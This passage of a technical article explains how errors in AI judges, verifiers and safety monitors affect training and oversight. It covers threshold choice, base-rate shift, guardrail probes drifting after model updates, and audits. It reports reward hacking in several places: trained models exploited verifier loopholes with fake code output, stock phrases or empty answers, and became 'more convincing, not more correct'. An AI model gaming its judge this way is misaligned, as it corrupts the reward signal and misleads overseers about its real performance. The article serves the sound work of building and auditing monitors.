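| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
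| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Patterned false accepts were far worse than patterned false rejects or accepting half of the bad answers at random. The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the text that came with them. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly, so the model kept some of its skill but stopped improving. To use "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and with training it came to do this in every answer. When the verifier accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

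A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial error rate than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced worse models, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Using a perfect verifier for some steps helped more. One step in ten was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two.

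These were planted errors on simple sums, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real AI judges. One judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In Plesner and colleagues' study, a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising, whereas a model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. Both judges passed more than 90% of the test results they should have passed, so false rejects were not the main difference. The study had only one run with each judge, which is too few to establish the cause.

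Patterned false accepts do not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak software tests with training on stronger ones. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the reward that looked undeserved went to code with real bugs. Yet performance on new problems stayed within a preset margin. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false accepts did not increase over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. This is also a reason to judge a training run on problems outside the training set, since the higher reward did not reflect a real gain in performance.

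### Hard labels, probabilities and omissions

A verifier that produces a score doesn't have to reduce it to 0 or 1. The reward could be 1 − p, where p is the recalibrated probability that the answer is bad, or the developer could leave doubtful answers out. Suppose half of a model's answers are bad, the scores are calibrated, and d′ is 2. The last column divides the gap by the reward's standard deviation, as GRPO does:

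| Reward | Gap between good and bad answers | Gap relative to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 0, threshold at 50% | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 1 or 0, but 0.5 when p is between 20% and 80% | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| 1 − p | 0.55 | 1.48 |

The probability gives the smallest gap but the clearest signal, because hard labels treat an answer at 51% the same as one at 99%. No other reward based on the same evidence can score higher in the last column, which is proportional to the correlation between the reward and the truth. But the advantage over hard labels is only about 8%, and it requires calibrated scores. Overconfident scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so using them directly is much like using hard labels. A graded reward may also help a model find a loophole, because each small change that raises the score also raises the reward.

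Giving doubtful answers a neutral 0.5 falls between the other two options. Dropping them raises the gap among the remaining answers to 0.86 but discards a third of the data, so the overall effect is about the same. Omitting an answer loses some data but avoids the risk of a wrong label, which would push the model in the wrong direction. However, doubtful answers may cluster. If a judge is unsure about every answer in one subject, the model learns nothing there. Egashira and colleagues note that the same happens if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject.

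There is little direct evidence, but Gupta and Joshi report one result that favours using verdicts to weight answers rather than to filter them. A model was trained without an answer key, with its own most common answer treated as the right one. A software tool checked the answers, but only 25% to 39% of those it approved were right. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote beat simple majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while using the tool as a hard filter made the results worse.

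### OpenAI's stricter checks for training

Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's deployed code reviewer to avoid false alarms, but they accept over-sensitive checks when training a coding model. One reason is that a deployed reviewer must often guess what the developer intended, while the training checks can use extra information about the task.

The consequences of errors support the same conclusion, since a false reject in training wastes one of many sampled answers, whereas a false alarm in deployment takes up a person's time. Of the experiments above, those with patterned errors support OpenAI's position most strongly. The worst false accepts destroyed the model's ability, while the worst false rejects lowered its score by nine points. Random errors support the position less clearly. False accepts did more harm in Rad and colleagues' experiment, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier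 rejected half of its good answers and only 6.1 when it accepted half of its bad ones. Ordinary false rejects also do harm. In one maths study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting an answer-checker's false rejects raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Moderate over-sensitivity is therefore acceptable. If the running example's monitor supplied the rewards, moving the criterion from 1 to 0.5 would lower J only from 0.68 to 0.62. Moving it to −1 would catch 99.9% of bad cases but reject 84% of good ones, for a J of 0.16. A stricter threshold also won't catch the most dangerous false accepts if the judge is confident in them. A judge that assigns a 1% risk to an empty answer will pass it at any practical threshold, so catching it requires a better judge or an additional check.

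Trębacz and colleagues add that a model trained to please an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious or stylised. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to do its sums in Chinese. Its arithmetic still improved, so a benchmark of right answers would have shown only a delay, but an English-speaking user would have found the model useless. This is a good reason to use separate verifiers for training and deployment, or at least separate thresholds. The experiments don't bear on the other half of OpenAI's position, that deployed reviewers should flag problems sparingly, because that is based on how developers react to false alarms.

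### Recovering a true rate from a judge's count

A company may also want to know what share of its agent's actions are bad, without blocking any of them. Counting the monitor's rejections can greatly overestimate that share. In the running example, the strict monitor with its criterion at 0.5 rejects 31% of actions when only 1% are bad. A criterion of about 2.47 would give the correct count, because the roughly 67 false rejects would equal the number of misses, but nobody could find that criterion without already knowing the share of bad actions.

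Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. Let π be the true share of bad cases, H the catch rate, F the false-reject rate and R the share of cases that the judge rejects. Rejections come from both kinds of case, so

R = πH + (1 − π)F = F + π(H − F)

Since H − F is J, solving for π gives

π = (R − F) / J

For the strict monitor, this is (0.3147 − 0.3085) / 0.6247, or 1%, as it should be.

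Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.6. If it rejects 40% of a model's answers, the true share of wrong ones is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.6, or 50%. If it rejects 16%, the true share is 10%. The raw count is too high when fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong and too low when more are, so this judge would make good and bad models look more alike than they are.

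In practice, H and F are estimates from labelled cases, and any error in them carries over. With n cases judged and m_bad and m_good cases labelled, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + π² × H(1 − H)/m_bad + (1 − π)² × F(1 − F)/m_good] / J²

J is the denominator again, this time squared, so halving it doubles the width of the interval even if nothing else changes. These are 95% intervals when half of the cases are really bad, the judge has rated a very large number of them, and people have labelled 100 of each kind. They leave out the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add:

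| Catch rate | False-reject rate | J | Interval for the share of bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 45% to 55% |
| 70% | 10% | 0.6 | 41% to 59% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 16% to 84% |

If people labelled 200 random cases and ignored the judge, the interval would be 43% to 57%. Only the best of these three judges gives a narrower interval, however many cases the other two rate. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a judge gives a more precise estimate than people alone only under some combinations of error rates and true share.

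Correcting a count is even harder when bad actions are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the monitor uses the running example's best threshold, an error of one percentage point in F moves the estimate by about 1.5 points. With labels on 2,000 randomly chosen actions, 20 of them bad, the corrected count would typically be off by about one point, while counting the bad actions among those 2,000 would be off by about 0.2 points. Almost all of the corrected count's error comes from the good cases, because they outnumber the bad ones by 99 to 1. Counting therefore needs different labels from setting a threshold, where most of the uncertainty comes from having too few bad cases. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind as a pilot, then using the formula to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

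The correction is more useful when a team can reuse the same labels. It remains valid if the share of bad cases changes, provided the judge's catch rate and false-reject rate stay the same. The average of recalibrated scores also estimates the share of bad cases, but those scores are calibrated to the old base rate, so when the true rate changes, their average changes by less.

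## Adjusting the threshold when the cases change

Recalibrated scores reflect the base rate of the cases used to fit them. If bad actions later become rarer, the scores overstate the risk, and if bad actions become more common, the scores understate it. A threshold can also become unsuitable because the monitor or its input has changed, which can make scores too high or too low. If a system keeps only the outputs with the lowest scores, those scores will tend to understate the risk. Each problem needs its own remedy, and the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing.

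### Updating a probability for a new base rate

Suppose that bad actions in the running example fall from 1% to 0.1% of the stream, or from 100 a day to 10, while bad actions and good actions each look the same as before. Researchers call this label shift. The likelihood ratio L of any given action stays the same. Since the odds that an action is bad equal the base-rate odds times L, dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels L. If π is the old base rate, π′ the new one, p the old probability and p′ the new one, then

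ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)]

The log-odds of every score therefore move by the same amount. Here the shift is −6.91 + 4.60 = −2.31, which divides the odds by about ten. The typical bad action's probability falls from 7% to 0.7%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction for any number of categories. The method multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

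The threshold on the corrected probability stays at 1/51, but the criterion on the evidence has to rise from 1.34 to 2.50. An engineer who left the scores uncorrected would need to raise the threshold on them from 2% to 17%. The table also shows the opposite change, a rise to 10%:

| New base rate | Criterion | Good actions rejected | Bad actions accepted | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.34 (old) | 898 | 2.6 | 1,025 |
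| 0.1% | 2.50 (corrected) | 62 | 6.9 | 408 |
| 10% | 1.34 (old) | 809 | 255 | 13,560 |
| 10% | 0.14 (corrected) | 3,990 | 32 | 5,570 |

The old threshold costs more than accepting everything after the fall (500 a day) and more than rejecting everything after the rise (9,000 a day). Overlooking the rise costs about 8,000 a day, compared with about 620 for overlooking the fall, so a team with limited time should look for rises first.

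### Estimating the new rate without labels

The correction for a judge's count, π = (R − F) / J, is one way to estimate the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this approach works even for biased or uncalibrated models, provided that label shift is the only change and the model rejects bad and good cases at different rates. In their hypothetical example, a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia starts predicting it for 5% of patients in January. The true rate is probably higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to predict that uncertain cases don't have it.

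In the running example, the old threshold rejects 964 actions a day when 1% are bad and 905 when 0.1% are. The difference is 0.59% of the stream, and dividing it by J (0.655) gives the correct fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of bad actions. A change in that share is easier to estimate than the share itself, because an error in the measured false-reject rate, F, affects both counts equally and mostly cancels. But the daily count varies by about 30 by chance, so the engineer would need a week or two of data.

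Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Convert every score to the estimated base rate with the log-odds formula.
3. Average the converted scores to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. In one test, a neural network trained on data split evenly between two categories was applied to data where one category made up 10%. EM estimated that share at 14.7%, and the counting method estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the probabilities with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. Five rounds were always enough in that test. The running example would need many more, since the first round lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.86%, but each round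 takes little computation.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says that EM requires reasonably accurate probabilities and that later work rarely mentions this assumption. Temperature scaling may not make the probabilities accurate enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left a systematic gap between the average prediction and the true share of each category. Platt scaling can close that gap because it fits a constant.

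Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried EM on the judge JEV. Because JEV had no training data for the tasks to supply an old base rate, they used its average prediction instead. When they changed the mix of categories, EM lowered the calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where JEV had been worst calibrated. It made no significant difference on three other datasets. Recalibrating on labelled cases helped far more.

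### When a small drift looks like a rarer threat

These methods can give a wrong base rate when something else has changed. If an update to the monitor lowered the evidence for every action by 0.04 standard deviations, rejections would also fall by about 59 a day. An engineer who read this as a fall in the base rate to 0.1% would move the criterion to 2.50 and raise the daily cost from 2,165 to about 3,510.

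The correction saves about 620 a day if bad actions really have become rarer and adds about 1,350 if they haven't, so the engineer should be at least 69% sure that they have before making it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) is similarly cautious about loan defaults, treating a changed base rate as one possible explanation for worsening calibration and testing whether the data fit it.

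### New equipment and new model versions

A monitor's inputs can change while the monitor stays the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 past mammograms from a Scottish screening service. At the vendor's preset threshold, the system would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service actually recalled 5.0%. The system ranked the images well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, so the vendor used some of the local images to calculate a new threshold.

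The recall rate under that threshold then jumped on a different date for each X-ray machine, coinciding with an upgrade to the machine's imaging software. Monthly recall ranged from 8% to 13% before the upgrade and from 24% to 39% after it, while the first human reader's rate stayed between about 3% and 8%. The remedy was to use a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old one and 0.43 for the new one. The newer images included so few cancers that the vendor needed 35 extra cases to set the second threshold. With both thresholds, the AI recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

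Updates to a language model can have similar effects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

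| Update | False-reject rate | Catch rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-following | 1.0% to 15.1% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In both cases, the area under the curve barely changed, so a team that checked only how well the probe ranked prompts would have noticed nothing. Most of the large rises occurred when a version trained to follow instructions replaced a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Few teams would make that switch without retesting. Three of the nine comparisons that mostly involved models already trained to follow instructions showed a change of this size. The two groups of comparisons also differed in how the models processed the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

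Changing the prompt template can affect a probe's results, but this effect is hard to separate from that of a change in the model. In three of the comparisons, the input format changed along with the model, for example through a new default system message. The probes then raised between 2.4 and 10.4 times as many false alarms on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim could not tell how much of this came from the format. Testing the format and the model separately would settle the question, and a team that controls its own prompt can usually do that. As with the two Mistral-Small releases that leaned in opposite directions, it isn't safe to assume that a threshold carries over.

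### Keeping the false-reject rate steady across versions

A team can correct for a new version of the model without labelling any new cases if it has stored enough harmless ones. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tried this, the average false-reject rate on other prompts came within 2% of its target. The reset does not restore the catch rate, which depends on how well the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the base Mistral model in the table, the catch rate fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the update and reset.

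Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a Cisco method that does this for every threshold at once. For each new release, the engineer sorts the scores of known good cases and calculates the share above each score. A fixed scale then converts that share into the score that users see. A published score of 0.3 always means that 1% of good cases score at least as high, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. Teams that block at 0.5 and raise an alert at 0.3 can keep those settings when the model changes.

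The number of good cases needed is roughly

n = 4 / (r² × f)

where f is the target false-reject rate and r is the acceptable relative error, at about 95% confidence. Holding a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 good cases, and holding a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. Berlin tested the method on card payments, using about 60,000 good ones to fit the scale and 139,315 others to check it. The 1% target gave 1.02%, the 0.1% target gave 0.1005%, and the 0.01% target gave 0.0093%, although that last figure rests on only 13 payments. The test used a single model, so it shows that the scale holds on new cases from the same source but not that it holds through a series of real updates.

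The sample of good cases must also contain no bad ones. If the engineer in the running example used unlabelled traffic instead, the 100 bad actions a day would account for many of the highest scores. A threshold meant to reject 1% of good actions would then reject only about 0.7%.

Holding the false-reject rate steady, like any cap, ignores the costs. Suppose a new version of the running example's monitor has a d′ of 3 instead of 2. Keeping the false-reject rate at 9% would cost about 1,130 a day, but the best threshold would reject only 4% of good actions and cost about 925. Holding the rate steady is a good way to avoid surprises on the day of an update, but once the team has labelled enough bad cases to measure the new catch rate, it should use the costs to choose the threshold again.

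### Keeping the output with the best score

Many systems generate several outputs and keep the one that a judge rates highest. Suppose that every candidate answer to a request has a true risk of 4%, and that the monitor scores each one at 1% or 7% with equal probability. The scores are right on average. If the system generates two answers and keeps the one with the lower score, the kept score is 1% three times out of four, so it averages 2.5%. With ten answers, it is almost always 1%. The kept answer's true risk is still 4%, which the cost rule would reject, but the system accepts an answer to nearly every such request, compared with half of them when it generates only one answer.

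This is called the optimiser's curse, a term that comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, as a post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e that of the errors in their scores. If both follow normal distributions, the best score among K candidates overstates the winner's quality by an average of

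κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. If errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real.

Smith and Winkler proposed pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example, someone who knew that all the answers carried a risk of 4% would ignore the difference between 1% and 7%. Recalibration has the same effect, but only if the engineer fits it on the right cases. A monitor can be calibrated over all requests and still give scores that differ only by chance among the answers to one request. The safest course is to fit the calibration curve on labelled outputs that the system kept.

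Average performance is also a poor guide to how well a judge picks a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the system picks at random and its picks average 0.74 in quality, even if the judge's scores track quality well across the whole dataset. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking the one sound output from a group than at choosing between it and a single flawed one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a larger group has more wrong choices.

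The winner's curse also affects the choice of a monitor's prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep any version that scored better on a small set of labelled questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on questions held back from the process. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate of the improvement was still typically off by about 6 points. An engineer who tries dozens of prompts for a monitor should therefore expect the chosen prompt's error rates to be worse than they looked, and should measure them again on cases not used to choose it.

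### Training against the judge

Training a model to earn a judge's approval is a stronger form of selection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the result on school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training rewarded the answers it approved. Zhou separately compared each answer with the correct one:

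| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge approved | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge approved | 65% | 91% |

Error rates measured before training were useless afterwards. Before training, the judge rejected about 35% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. Using those rates in the formula for correcting a judge's count would give an estimate of 8% for the trained model's share of wrong answers, when the true share was 80%.

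The problem was worse than usual because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The approval rate can exceed the share of right answers by at most the share of wrong answers, so higher accuracy limits the gap. When the model did reason step by step and got about 84% right, the gap after training was 9 points instead of 74. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so using them as a second check gave limited protection. Having the judge work out its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%.

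Moving the threshold cannot fix a monitor that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A team that trains a model against a monitor needs a check that never feeds into the reward, such as known answers or human labels. It should also measure the monitor's error rates on the model's newest outputs.

### Audits and drift checks

Labels on rejected cases don't measure misses, and they can make a failing monitor look better. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the second Mistral update in the table would raise the probe's precision from about 43% to 87%, and users would complain less, but the catch rate would fall by half. A random audit of accepted cases would reveal the drop.

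Such audits take longer to detect a change when bad cases are rare. At the running example's best threshold, about 0.28% of accepted actions are bad. If a team labels 100 randomly chosen accepted actions a day, it will find eight or nine bad ones in a typical month. If it investigates whenever it finds 14 or more in a month, it will have a false alarm in about one month out of 20. If misses double, it will have an 80% chance of noticing in any given month.

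Rescoring a fixed set of stored cases gives an answer on the day of an update. Shire and Kim tested a check that uses the average and spread of the stored harmless prompts' scores to estimate whether the false-reject rate has at least doubled or halved. It caught 92% of changes that large and gave a false alarm on 10% of the other comparisons. Counting how many stored prompts scored above the threshold worked about as well, but a check based on the area under the ROC curve caught only 2% of the large changes.

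Comparing these signals helps narrow down the cause:

| Stored cases, rescored | Live rejection rate | Audits of accepted cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Either | The model, prompt or output format |
| Unchanged | Changed | Either | The base rate, the kind of cases or the equipment that produces them |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | More misses | New kinds of bad case, or selection for low scores |

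Stored cases would not have revealed the mammography problem, because the AI had not changed and the stored images came from the old software. The jump in the recall rate became clear only when the researchers plotted the rate separately for each machine. A monitor's owner can likewise split the rejection rate by customer, tool and software version.

Before replacing a monitor, a team can run the new version beside the old one, so that both score the same live cases but only the old one acts. Any difference in total loss comes from the cases where their verdicts differ, so the team can compare the two versions by labelling a sample of those cases. That sample won't include bad cases that both versions accept, which is another reason to keep the random audit going.

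In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites, with thresholds set using images from around 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to stay within two percentage points of the human rate. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service, which met the target, but only to 10% at the other.

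They had to rely on the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. The whole run included only 73 cancers in 9,266 screenings, and the mix of women varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see. A silent run of a few weeks can therefore show that a threshold rejects far too much, but showing that the catch rate has fallen may take much longer.
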